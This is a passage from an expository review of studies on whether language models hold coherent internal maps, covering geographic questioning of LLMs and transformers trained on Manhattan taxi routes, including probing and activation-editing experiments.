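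Leo's objection also suggests that a model could learn from tables which pairs of coordinates correspond to land, and learn separately from travel writing where Perth is. The two might disagree, in which case the model's geographic information would not be coherent.

Other readers thought the question format hides knowledge. A person who can draw a good world map may not know what lies at 20° S, 45° E. One reader had asked GPT-4 in March 2023 to draw countries by writing computer code, and judged that the drawings showed more about relative positions than the grid did. Henry had avoided drawings, expecting a caricature that had little to do with the model's knowledge. Drawings could also mislead because the web contains many maps written as code, so a model might reproduce an outline of Australia without connecting it to the coordinates of any Australian town.

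### Countries and their borders

The same method can reconstruct borders if the answers are country names instead of "Land" or "Water". *Biased Geolocation in LLMs* (Stillman and Kruspe, 2025) picked 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries and asked four models to name the country. The best model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, named the right country for 40 percent of the points and a country on the right continent for 83 percent. It got 66 percent of countries right in Europe but only 17 percent in Africa. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters got only 18 percent right overall.

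These scores alone can't distinguish a distorted map from a habit of giving default answers. A shifted map might place points in Ghana in neighbouring Togo, whereas default answers would give one country's name to points scattered across a continent. Stillman and Kruspe found signs of default answers. The smaller Llama 3 model named South Africa and Mozambique more often than any other country, while the larger one favoured China and Italy. The number of times the larger model named a country had a correlation of 0.61 with the country's population.

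Decoupes and Guille (2026), in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, worked in the opposite direction, from names to coordinates. They asked Llama, Mistral and Qwen models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. They then drew the national outline by connecting the positions a model gave for cities near the border, in order of their direction from the country's center. The best model, Mistral-Small-24B, had an average error of 87 km across all the municipalities, and its outline is much closer to the real one than that of an older 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They also found that storing a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory makes the coordinates less accurate. Stillman and Kruspe had done this only to the larger Llama 3 model, which may partly explain its poor score.

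The older model's worst distortions came from missing minus signs. Some Mistral and Llama models failed to write negative longitudes, so cities west of the Greenwich meridian appeared at the same distance east of it. Brest, at the tip of Brittany, is at about 4.5° W, so dropping the minus sign moves it some 660 km east, into Champagne. The map of France then looks folded along the meridian, though the model may well place Brest correctly internally and make the error only when it writes the number.

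Decoupes and Guille could have checked this, because they also fitted linear probes to the same models' activations. They fitted each probe to 100 of the cities and tested it on the other 900. If a probe put Brest in the west while the model's answers put it in the east, the error would arise after the stage that the probe reads. But they published only the overall spread of the probes' errors and did not compare those errors, city by city, with the errors in the answers.

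### Austria's federal states

In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the borders between Austria's federal states. They laid out a grid of 840 points, 10 km apart, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which state each point was in. They asked each question five times and kept the most frequent answer. GPT-4o was right for 81 percent of the points and Gemini for 86 percent. Always answering "Lower Austria", the largest state, would have been right for 23 percent.

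The published scores for each state allow a rough calculation of how much territory the models gave it. The table shows how many points each model assigned to four of the states, with the number correct in brackets.

| State | Actual points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salzburg | 73 | 65 (34) | 73 (64) |
| Tyrol | 125 | 169 (125) | 129 (118) |
| Burgenland | 37 | 53 (30) | 55 (35) |
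| Vorarlberg | 26 | 18 (18) | 21 (21) |

The Salzburg rebuilt from GPT-4o's answers is nearly the right size, but about half of it lies in other states. Its Tyrol includes every point in the real state and 44 points outside it. The two models' errors differ for Salzburg, but both make Burgenland much too large and Vorarlberg too small. Similar training text could explain the errors they share.

Abbasi and colleagues also asked both models for the elevation at each of the 840 points. *GPT4GEO* (2023) had earlier tested GPT-4 on elevations along three lines through the Alps and northern Italy, and found that its answers reflected the terrain well. Each prompt in that experiment contained ten points, so the model could adjust its answers to fit one another. In the Austrian data, both models captured the general terrain, but their elevations were too low on average, by 114 m for GPT-4o and 44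 m for Gemini.

Because GPT-4o gave both a state and an elevation for the same points, its answers can be tested for coherence. If it names the wrong state for part of Salzburg because its map of the area is shifted, it should also misplace the peaks and valleys there by a similar distance in the same direction. If it puts them in the right places, the error concerns only the names of the states. Abbasi and colleagues analysed the two sets of answers separately.

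### Regions without official borders

Some regions have no agreed border, so researchers can't simply score a model's version as right or wrong. In *Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions*, Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much models agree with one another. They mapped the Alps, Kashmir, the Sahara and the division between Northern and Southern California on grids with cells 20 km wide. For each cell, they asked the models whether its centre was inside the region (or, for California, which half it was in). They separately asked the models to score how similar the location was to the region, from 0 to 1.

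To compare two models' yes-or-no maps, they used the Jaccard index:

J = (cells that both models include) ÷ (cells that at least one model includes)

They also computed Moran's I, which measures how closely each cell's value resembles those of its neighbours. It is near 1 for smooth patches and near 0 for random speckle. In the table, the middle columns give ranges over pairs of models, and the last column gives ranges over individual models. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and, except for the Sahara, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

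| Region | Overlap of yes-or-no maps (J) | Correlation of similarity scores | Moran's I |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.79–0.87 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Alps | 0.53–0.60 | 0.82–0.86 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Sahara | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Kashmir | 0.23–0.64 | 0.14–0.47 | 0.33–0.90 |

The overlap scores for California and the Alps need different baselines. Two models that each assigned a random half of California to the north would have an overlap of about 0.33. The Alps fill roughly a seventh of the countries on the grid, so random maps of that size would have an overlap of only 0.08. California still has the higher agreement after allowing for this. Karimi and colleagues think this is because English-language text describes the Alps and California far more thoroughly than Kashmir or the Sahara.

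The Sahara maps contain errors unrelated to deserts. GPT-4o's yes-or-no map has a diagonal streak across it. The line where latitude equals longitude crosses the study area from the Gulf of Guinea to Egypt, so the streak could have the same cause as the cross on the Qwen map. The researchers also found isolated cells near 0° N, 0° E, a spot in the Gulf of Guinea that geographers call Null Island because faulty database records collect there. They suggest that the models learned such errors from their training data, which would support Leo's objection about tables of coordinates.

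Karimi and colleagues come closest to comparing two ways of asking, one that gives yes-or-no answers and one that gives similarity scores. If a model's two maps of a region came from one stored version, the yes-or-no map should look like the similarity map with every score above some cut-off counted as a yes. DeepSeek-V3's maps of the Sahara don't fit this pattern, because its yes-or-no answers are so noisy that the desert is hard to make out, while its similarity scores vary smoothly. In Kashmir, GPT-4o's and Gemini's yes-or-no answers overlap fairly well (0.64), but their similarity scores have a correlation of only 0.25. This seems to be mainly because Gemini's scores are so patchy.

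Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because the answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the questions ten times. But the two questions differ slightly in meaning. A mountain valley in another part of the Himalayas may be very similar to Kashmir without being in it. The researchers didn't calculate how well each model's two maps match, though anyone could do so from their published data.

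Lin (2026), in *Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience?*, also used two methods, but on different regions. For 127 Chicago neighbourhoods, Lin had GPT-4o list the corners of each boundary as addresses, which Google's geocoding service turned into points. Most of the resulting boundaries overlapped by more than 50 percent with boundaries drawn by residents, who gave 4,529 responses. For Central Ohio, several models judged whether each of 67 cities was in the region, and their answers matched those of 232 people well. The Chicago geometry came partly from Google, since GPT-4o had to know which streets bound a neighbourhood but not where those streets are.

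### Sights within a city

Löw and Krisp (2025), in *Right and Wrong*, asked ChatGPT for tourist sights in ten European cities, with coordinates, and compared the coordinates with OpenStreetMap. The sights were only a few kilometres apart, and the average error was about 1.3 km. In seven of the ten cities, ChatGPT placed the sights closer to the city centre, on average, than they really are.

The drift towards the centre was strong in only a few cities. In Vienna, the sights are 1,331 m from the centre on average, but ChatGPT put them at 628 m. In Porto, the figures were 2,034 m and 1,036 m. In Paris, the difference was 46 m, and in Istanbul, Prague and Augsburg, ChatGPT put the sights too far out on average. Löw and Krisp don't claim a general rule because they had so few cities, with between 6 and 28 usable sights in each.

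Random error can't easily explain why ChatGPT placed Vienna's sights too close to the centre, because random error tends to move points outward. If ChatGPT's average error of 1,150 m had been in random directions, the sights' typical distance from the centre would have grown to about 1,750 m. Löw and Krisp suggest that the city's name dominates the prompt and that its usual coordinates are those of the centre. The model would then give coordinates near the centre when it lacks precise information about a sight's location.

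Abbasi and colleagues separated random from systematic error by asking models for the coordinates of one monument, St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck, 100 times. Gemini's answers varied by only about 20 m but centred on a point 316 m too far north. GPT-4o's answers varied more and were on average 214 m too far north. The researchers think several more famous landmarks to the north pull the estimates towards them.

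Neither study shows whether the drift comes from a map in the model or from the way the model produces coordinates. ChatGPT's coordinates for Vienna imply a city centre about half its real size. If ChatGPT used the same shrunken layout to answer questions about distance, it would give a distance of about 1 km for two sights that are 2 km apart. If it gave the right distance, its coordinates and distances would not come from the same layout.

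### Do different questions give the same errors?

At every scale, correct answers agree with each other because they all match the Earth, so only errors can show whether a model uses one map or several separate sources of information. If several kinds of question produce the same unusual distortion, the model probably uses the same layout to answer them, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils give the same odd wrong answer.

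One of Henry's readers proposed asking a model to draw the world and checking whether the errors in the drawing match those on the land-or-water map. Another suggested asking the model to imagine starting in Paris and travelling some distance north and east, and to say whether it is on land. That reader predicted the resulting map would be more accurate near Paris than far away. A single stored layout should produce the same distortions from any starting city, after allowing for errors in the model's arithmetic.

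Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Bhandari and colleagues found that the wording of a request changes the average error, but that finding doesn't show whether the remaining errors point in the same direction. Researchers could also include the method in *GPT4GEO*, which drew the outlines of geographic features from coordinates that GPT-4 supplied.

The Qwen model with the huge Australia would be a good subject. Researchers could map the continent from land-or-water questions, then ask in separate conversations for the coordinates of a hundred coastal towns, the distances between them and a drawn outline. If the model has one oversized Australia, it should place the towns too far out by the same amounts as the mapped coastline, and the distance it gives from Perth to Sydney should be well above the true figure of about 3,300 km. If the towns and distances are right, only the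 link between coordinates and land is distorted.

The comparison should use the direction of each error as well as its size, because any method will do badly on obscure places. It also has to allow for random error, which weakens the match between two sets of errors:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of method A × reliability of method B)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a method's errors that isn't random, which researchers can estimate by asking every question twice. If it is 0.5 for both methods, their measured errors will have a correlation of only 0.5 even if the underlying errors are identical.

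Researchers would also need to compare models, since different models learn some of the same mistakes from text. If the coordinates and distances Qwen gives share errors that Llama's answers don't have, those errors probably come from Qwen's own layout.

A mismatch between a model's coordinates and its distances would be harder to interpret, because missing minus signs would cause a mismatch even if both came from one good map. Researchers would first have to remove such errors. The test also depends on the model making other errors, and the best recent models make few about well-known places, so it would have to use small towns and minor stretches of coast.

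## Does a model trained on taxi routes recover the street map of Manhattan?

When a general language model gives inconsistent answers about places, researchers can't easily tell whether it has a poor map or has learned from texts that disagree. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, avoided this problem by training models only on driving directions for Manhattan. The models are small transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Llama, trained from scratch. Their vocabulary consists only of intersections, compass directions and an end-of-trip marker, so their training data contain no sentences about New York. Researchers can use these models to test whether learning to predict the next turn is enough to produce a coherent street map, but not to find out what a general language model has learned about the city.

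### Turning trips into text

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leads from one intersection to a neighbouring one and is labelled with one of eight compass directions, such as N or SW. No intersection has two outgoing streets with the same label, so a starting point and a list of directions determine exactly one route.

The researchers took the start and end points of about 3.4 million trips from the city's taxi records for early 2014. They then generated routes in three ways.

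| Training routes | How the researchers made them | Number of routes | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | The shortest route between each pickup and drop-off | 2.9 million | 89 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | The shortest route after adding random traffic delays, with 50 versions of the traffic | 31 million | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | Random legal turns from a random intersection, for 3 to 100 steps | 91 million | 1.5 billion parameters |

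Each route begins with its origin and destination, followed by the turns and the end marker. For a random walk, the destination is wherever the walk ended. The third model learned from random walks, which make no use of the taxi records. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas named this model TaxiGPT (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026).

### Nearly perfect turn by turn

Vafa and colleagues tested the models on pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data. The models produced valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of these pairs, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time. When given the first part of a real route, all three models assigned the highest probability to a legal next turn nearly 100 percent of the time.

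The researchers also fitted linear probes to the models' last layer to identify the taxi's current intersection. The probes were right 91 percent of the time for the shortest-path model, 92 percent for the noisy one and 99 percent for the random-walk model, compared with 10 percent for an untrained transformer.

Vafa and colleagues argue that a model can score highly on single moves and still have serious problems. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

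Random guessing succeeds much less often with taxi routes. An intersection has just over two outgoing streets on average, so a random choice among the eight directions would be legal only about 27 percent of the time. A score near 100 percent therefore requires a good deal of information about where the taxi is. But the test checks only one turn at a time, so it can't distinguish between two intersections with the same exits.

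### Two routes to one corner

To test more than one turn, Vafa and colleagues treated the street map as a deterministic finite automaton, a finite set of states with rules for which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. Each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination, because the end marker is legal only at the destination. Adding one state for a finished trip gives 4,580² + 1 states, or about 21 million.

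A model recovers the automaton if, after any route to any state, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal ones. A model that predicts next turns perfectly provably meets this standard, but one whose predictions are almost perfect may fall far short of it, as the Connect Four program shows.

The two tests are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about automata. All routes to the same state have the same legal continuations. If the automaton has no superfluous states, then for any two different states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. That continuation may be many moves long.

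Suppose two taxis start at the same corner and have the same destination. One goes east and then north, the other goes north and then east, and both reach corner D. From D, a taxi can legally go two blocks east and then turn south. The table gives invented probabilities that a model might assign to these turns after each route.

| Next turns from D | After "east, north" | After "north, east" |
|---|---|---|
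| East | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| East again | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| South | 0.30 | 0.004 |

Vafa and colleagues count a turn as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01. This model accepts "east, east, south" after the first route but not after the second, even though both routes end at the same corner. The researchers call this a compression error because the model has failed to compress the two routes into one state, and a test of only the next turn would not detect it.

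A distinction error is the opposite mistake, in which the model treats two different places as one. Suppose a street also leads east from corner F, but no street leads south from the corner two blocks along it. The model makes a distinction error if it accepts "east, east, south" after routes to both D and F.

For the compression test, the researchers sampled two routes of equal length that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They had the model generate 30 complete continuations of one route. The pair scored 1 if the model accepted every turn of all 30 after the other route, and 0 otherwise. For the distinction test, they computed recall and precision. Recall is the share of continuations legal from only one of two states that the model also accepts from only that state. Precision is the share of continuations the model accepts from only one state that are legal from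 only that state.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The paper's main result is the gap between the first two columns and the third. The probe finds the right intersection almost every time, but the models' continuations often depend on how the taxi got there. The random-walk model scored 100 percent on compression when the continuations were one turn long, and 50 percent when they ran to the end of the trip.

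Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result for shortest paths in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* by training a new model of the same design. It produced valid routes 99.3 percent of the time but had a compression score of 0.11. The best of their alternative training methods, which also had the model predict several turns ahead, raised the score only to 0.14.

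The noisy model is as large as the random-walk model but had the lowest compression score of the three, so size doesn't explain the random-walk model's better scores. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that variety matters. He compares random walks to Othello games between random players, which include bad moves that champions would never make. Training data limited to the best routes seldom shows what happens after any other turn.

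The distinction scores of the two shortest-path models are hard to interpret. A navigation system that had a perfect map and always recommended the shortest route would give almost no probability to legal but roundabout turns. The test would count those turns as rejected, so the system would have low recall. The compression test doesn't have this problem, since such a system would recommend the same route from a corner however the taxi had reached it. The low compression scores are therefore better evidence that these two models lack a coherent map.

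### How small errors add up

A model can choose a legal turn almost every time and still often produce routes that contain an illegal one. If each turn is legal with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 50-turn route is entirely legal with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

The compression test is even stricter. If 30 continuations have 60 turns each, the model has to accept all 1,800 turns to pass. If one turn in 2,600 fell below the threshold at random, the model would fail half the time. The random-walk model's score of 0.50 is therefore compatible with very rare errors.

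The shortest-path model treats many pairs of routes to the same corner quite differently, and rare lapses can't account for its score. Vafa and colleagues found that it scored 0.14 when tested with 10 continuations and 0.10 with 30. If every continuation had the same small chance of failing, the score with 30 would have been 0.14³, or about 0.003. Instead, most pairs of routes failed within the first few continuations, while a minority passed consistently.

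The threshold also matters a great deal for the random-walk model. The next table gives its scores in a smaller run with different thresholds.

| Minimum probability for an accepted turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

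Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. They note that the lowest one gives nearly perfect compression but very poor distinction, because the model then accepts many illegal turns. But at a threshold of 0.0001, the model comes fairly close to passing on all three measures. Many of its compression errors at the standard threshold must involve turns that were improbable after one of the routes but still much more probable than most illegal turns.

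A transformer can pass the compression test. Vafa and colleagues also applied it to two existing Othello models, checking whether each model allows the same continuations after different openings that lead to the same position. A model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Othello games have at most 60 moves, though, while taxi routes can have almost 100.

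More training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller but equally deep transformer on the random walks. They used six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. The model reached a compression score of 0.65, and a version also trained to predict its own next activation reached 0.71. These scores are not fully comparable with the original 0.50, because the new test included only destinations within 50 moves of the origin. But they suggest that part of the original random-walk model's incoherence came from stopping its training early.

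### Drawing the map

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the implicit map of each model from its routes. They picked 6,400 random pairs of intersections and had each model generate a route between each pair. Their algorithm starts with all 4,580 intersections in their real positions and no streets, then follows the routes one at a time.

At each turn, the algorithm first checks whether it has already drawn a street with the right label. If not, it adds the real street with that label. If the real map has no such street, the turn is impossible, and the algorithm invents a street. It considers every intersection within half a mile, counts how many of the route's remaining turns would be possible from each, and draws the street to the intersection that allows the most.

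Suppose a route has the turns "north, northwest, east, east", but no street runs northwest from the intersection after the first turn. If the last two turns are possible from an intersection six blocks south, the algorithm may draw a street labelled "northwest" that leads south.

The algorithm abandons a route if it needs a new street at an intersection that already has four outgoing streets, the highest number on the real map. It also counts a route as failed if the route ends anywhere but its destination. In other versions, Vafa and colleagues raised the limit to eight streets or allowed invented streets up to a mile long.

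In the map reconstructed from the random-walk model, many invented streets cross over the real ones like flyovers, and some have impossible orientations, such as one labelled "northwest" that leads east. Vafa and colleagues say the map "bears little resemblance to the actual streets of Manhattan". The maps from the other two models, and the versions with looser limits, also contain many impossible streets.

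Both the model and the algorithm shape these pictures. The model's output supplies the label "northwest", but the algorithm chooses where the street ends without checking whether that place is to the northwest. If it had considered only intersections in the right direction, the map would have contained no streets with impossible orientations, though the algorithm would probably have failed on more routes. The drawing method adds to the effect, because when a label doesn't match an endpoint, the line leaves the intersection in the labelled direction and then loops back to the endpoint.

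The algorithm also adds a permanent street to the map for every impossible turn, unless it abandons the route at that point. Suppose 99.9 percent of a model's turns were legal. Over 6,400 routes of 50 turns each, it would still make 320 impossible turns, enough to cover the map with invented streets. Sampling more routes would make the map worse even if the model stayed the same.

The published procedure does not remove the streets it invented for a route that it later abandoned. It failed to complete 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes with the settings used for the main picture, and 1,323 with the loosest settings. Only about 20 percent of the routes, or roughly 1,280, were invalid to begin with, so the invented streets may not have made many invalid routes possible. A good number of the streets in the picture probably belong to routes that the algorithm never completed. Under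 the stricter limit, these leftover streets can also use up an intersection's four places and keep the algorithm from adding a real street there.

The reconstruction keeps every real intersection in its real place and includes as many real streets as possible. It doesn't test whether a different street network would fit the routes better. An impossible street therefore shows that a route conflicts with the real map of Manhattan, but not necessarily that the routes conflict with one another, which incoherence would require.

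Some pairs of routes can't both fit on any street map. If one trip goes from A to B with the single turn "east", and another goes from A to C with the same turn, then A would need two different streets labelled "east". Vafa and colleagues use this case to explain why their algorithm can fail. They don't report how many such contradictions occur, though a count would be direct evidence of incoherence.

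### The control with corrupted routes

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model might have the right map but make occasional errors. They took routes that were valid on the real map and changed the label of one randomly chosen turn in 20 percent of them, to match the share of the random-walk model's routes that were invalid. The map the algorithm built from this set was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one it built from the model's routes.

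The contrast may be stronger than the matching percentages suggest. When Beckmann and colleagues generated similar trips with the same model, about 19 percent failed to reach the destination, but only 8.5 percent of all trips included an impossible turn. The other failed trips stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. If the original routes were similar, the control produced the cleaner map even though more of its routes had impossible turns than the model's did.

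The control therefore shows that isolated label errors, at the rate at which the model's routes fail, don't produce a map as tangled as the model's, so the algorithm doesn't produce such a tangled map from every kind of error.

But the errors in the corrupted routes are unusually easy to repair, because after the changed turn, the rest of the route continues correctly from the next intersection. Suppose a taxi goes one block north and the researchers change the label of that turn to "northwest". The algorithm can draw one short street, wrongly labelled "northwest", to the corner one block north, and every later turn will then fit.

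Other errors would distort the reconstructed map more. A driver with a perfect street map might believe that the taxi is on 42nd Street when it is on 34th. The driver's next turns would be legal on 42nd Street, but some would be impossible on 34th. The algorithm would have to connect the two places with a long invented street, or add several streets if later turns did not fit either. If the driver then mistook the taxi's position again, the map would become even more tangled.

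A model could fail in the same way if it had the right connections between intersections but lost track of the taxi's position. The control can't rule this out, because the researchers corrupted single labels rather than positions. A better control would take a valid route and, from a random point onwards, continue it as if the taxi were at a different intersection. If such routes produced a map as tangled as the model's, we couldn't tell from the map whether the model had the wrong connections or had lost track of the taxi's position.

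Either fault would make the model's outputs incoherent, since no single street map would fit them all. The control does not show whether an incoherent map inside the model is the cause.

### Detours

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models could handle detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn. They either picked this turn at random or, in the adversarial version, took the legal turn the model had ranked lowest. They made sure the destination could always still be reached within the 100-move limit. The table gives the share of trips that ended in a valid route.

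| Training routes | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
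| Random walks | Adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model seems to have failed on most trips that included even one detour. Routes in its training data have about 38 turns on average. If each turn has a 1 percent chance of a detour, about 0.99³⁸, or 68 percent, of trips of that length will have no detour. The model completed 69 percent of trips in the test with random detours, so it must have failed on nearly all those with a detour. Zhong and colleagues also found a 69 percent success rate for their new model in a larger test of 1,000 trips.

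After a wrong turn, a driver with a street map could plan a new route from the next corner, but the two shortest-path models apparently can't. They had no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, because a taxi on a shortest path never makes one, so we can't infer from this result how much of the street network they have learned. But whatever they have learned doesn't work as a map for planning new routes.

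The random-walk model, by contrast, completed 93 percent of trips even when half of the turns were subject to adversarial detours. Its success rate fell to 51 percent only when 75 percent of turns were. That drop is real, but the estimate is rough, with a standard error of 5 points. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 trips, the model completed 63 percent. In a separate run with 10,000 trips, about 70 percent of the failures involved an impossible turn, and in the rest the model ended the trip in the wrong place.

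Vafa and colleagues regard the detour results as support for their compression and distinction tests, because the random-walk model did best on all of them. Teoh and colleagues' results weaken this link by showing that one model can handle detours about as well as another while continuing routes less consistently. With random detours at 75 percent of turns, their ordinary transformer completed 85 percent of trips. A model they trained to predict several turns jointly completed 87 percent, although its compression score was only 0.32, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary model.

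### Distant destinations

The trips that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct their maps differed from those in the training data. A random walk often doubles back, so even a long one tends to end near its start. Beckmann and colleagues calculated that in the random-walk training data, the destination was a median of 9 moves from the origin by the quickest route. For the 6,400 trips used to reconstruct the map, the median was 32 moves.

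Vafa and colleagues were aware of the difference, and report that the share of valid routes fell from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent on these trips. They therefore drew a second set of maps from trips that resembled each model's training data, which also contained many impossible streets. But they used 50,000 routes per map instead of 6,400. If up to 5 percent of the routes were invalid, each map could include as many as 2,500 invalid routes, about twice as many as the original map of the random-walk model. One would therefore expect a tangled map even from a much lower error rate.

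Distance to the destination also affects the score on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues chose pairs of 12-turn routes that met at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. The score was 0.98 when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Longer continuations, which give the model more opportunities to fail, account for only part of this drop. Continuations to destinations 31 to 45 moves away were almost as long as those to the most distant destinations, but the score was 0.70.

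If the model had confused the place where the routes met, at least some of the pairs should have failed with nearby destinations too. Instead, the test seems to have picked up errors the model made later, on the way to distant destinations. The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that it treats a single corner as two places.

The timing of the impossible turns supports the same conclusion. In Beckmann and colleagues' trips, 57 percent of these turns occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 5.4 percent of positions in these trips met both conditions, so impossible turns were about 24 times as frequent at those positions as at others. In the training data, only 0.1 percent of positions met both conditions.

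A false street in the model's stored map should cause errors whenever a route passes that corner, whether early or late in the trip. If the model instead loses track of the taxi's position on long trips, most of its errors should come late, and this model's do. This pattern doesn't prove that the stored map is correct, but Beckmann and colleagues also looked for the map in the model's activations and found an accurate one.

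## Was the taxi model's map broken, or its use of the map?

The random-walk model's routes alone can't show whether it learned the wrong streets or learned the right ones but lost track of the taxi's position. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of the model's activations that looked separately for the taxi's position, the streets around it and the direction of its destination. They concluded that the model has a highly faithful map but sometimes fails to locate the taxi on it.

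### A direction for every intersection

The researchers began with averages. For each intersection, they collected the model's activations at one layer from many moments when a taxi was there. They then subtracted the average activation over all positions:

feature of an intersection = mean activation at that intersection − mean activation everywhere

The result is a difference-in-means feature, a direction in activation space. Averaging cancels most of what differs between rides, such as earlier turns, and leaves what all visits to the intersection have in common. Unlike a linear probe, the method has no fitted weights.

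To locate a taxi on a new ride, the researchers found the intersection whose mean activation was closest to the current activation. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right intersection 99.7 percent of the time on 4,000 held-out rides, compared with 98.1 percent for a linear probe. In a second set of rides, for 99.6 percent of intersections, the method was correct on at least 90 percent of visits.

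Vafa and colleagues had already reached 99 percent with their own probe and did not regard it as proof of a good map. But the model's input contains only the origin, the destination and the turns, and neither a linear probe nor an average could trace the route through the streets by itself. To represent the position, the model must have learned where each turn leads, at least on rides like those in its training data.

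### Moving the taxi inside the model

Researchers may be able to read a position from the model's activations even if the model never uses it, so Beckmann and colleagues edited the position to see whether the model's moves changed. They picked two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. Suppose the destination is east of X and north of T. When the taxi reached X, they subtracted 1.5 times X's feature from the layer 11 activation and added 1.5 times T's. If the model gets the taxi's position from these features, it should now choose "north", even though its input still describes a taxi at X.

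In 200 test scenes, the model chose the move for T 93 percent of the time after the edit and never without it. When the researchers used the features of random intersections instead, the model chose that move 8 percent of the time. They then ran almost 25,000 scenes covering 4,202 intersections. The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0 percent of these intersections, and in every scene for 65.8 percent. On average, it raised the probability of the predicted move from 10 to 57 percent.

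This is much stronger evidence that a model uses its map than Chen and colleagues obtained when they moved Tokyo inside GPT-Neo. That edit shifted the scores of whole regions but didn't change the answer. But the destination in the taxi test was always one move away, so the test shows that the model can pick the last turn from an inserted position, not that it could plan a long route from there.

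### Where the streets lead

To check the streets, the researchers first looked at the exits from each intersection. They took the intersection's mean activation at layer 31 and applied the model's final step, which converts activations into probabilities for the next token. When they counted every move with a probability above 1 percent as legal, they got exactly the right set of exits for 99.4 percent of intersections. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from routes had many false exits. If those exits came from the model's stored map, many of them should have appeared in this test.

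The model could represent the right exits from an intersection but the wrong destinations. To check, Beckmann and colleagues ran what they call the steering test. They inserted one intersection's feature, gave the model a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. They replaced the other activations in the prompt with averages so that no particular ride could supply the answer. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6 percent of the 8,934 streets they tested and was in the top five for 93.3 percent.

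In a map drawn from the first-ranked intersections, almost a quarter of the streets would lead to the wrong place, so this result doesn't establish a faithful map by itself. But the test also withholds information that the model normally uses. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers deleted the position information from earlier steps and then read the taxi's current position. Accuracy fell from 99.8 to 14.8 percent. It was 60.0 percent when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 91.7 percent when they kept the last six. The model apparently combines several recent positions to work out where the taxi is, and the steering test gives it only one.

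A second test used ordinary rides. For each of the eight moves, the researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts the feature of the intersection the move would reach. They tested the formulas at intersections they had left out of the fitting, and included legal moves the taxi didn't take. The prediction was closest to the right intersection 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.03 percent for formulas fitted to shuffled targets. The fitting may contribute to this score, but the steering test involves no fitting, so the two results support each other.

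The two tests disagree about the smaller random-walk model that Teoh and colleagues trained. The fitted formulas scored 81.9 percent, but the steering test put the right intersection in the top five for only 39.7 percent of streets. Beckmann and colleagues treat a high steering score as sufficient but not necessary evidence of a street, because in their own training run of the same design, the steering score fell while the model's navigation improved. A low steering score therefore can't count against a map, so the evidence for streets in the smaller model depends on the fitted formulas.

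### A compass for the destination

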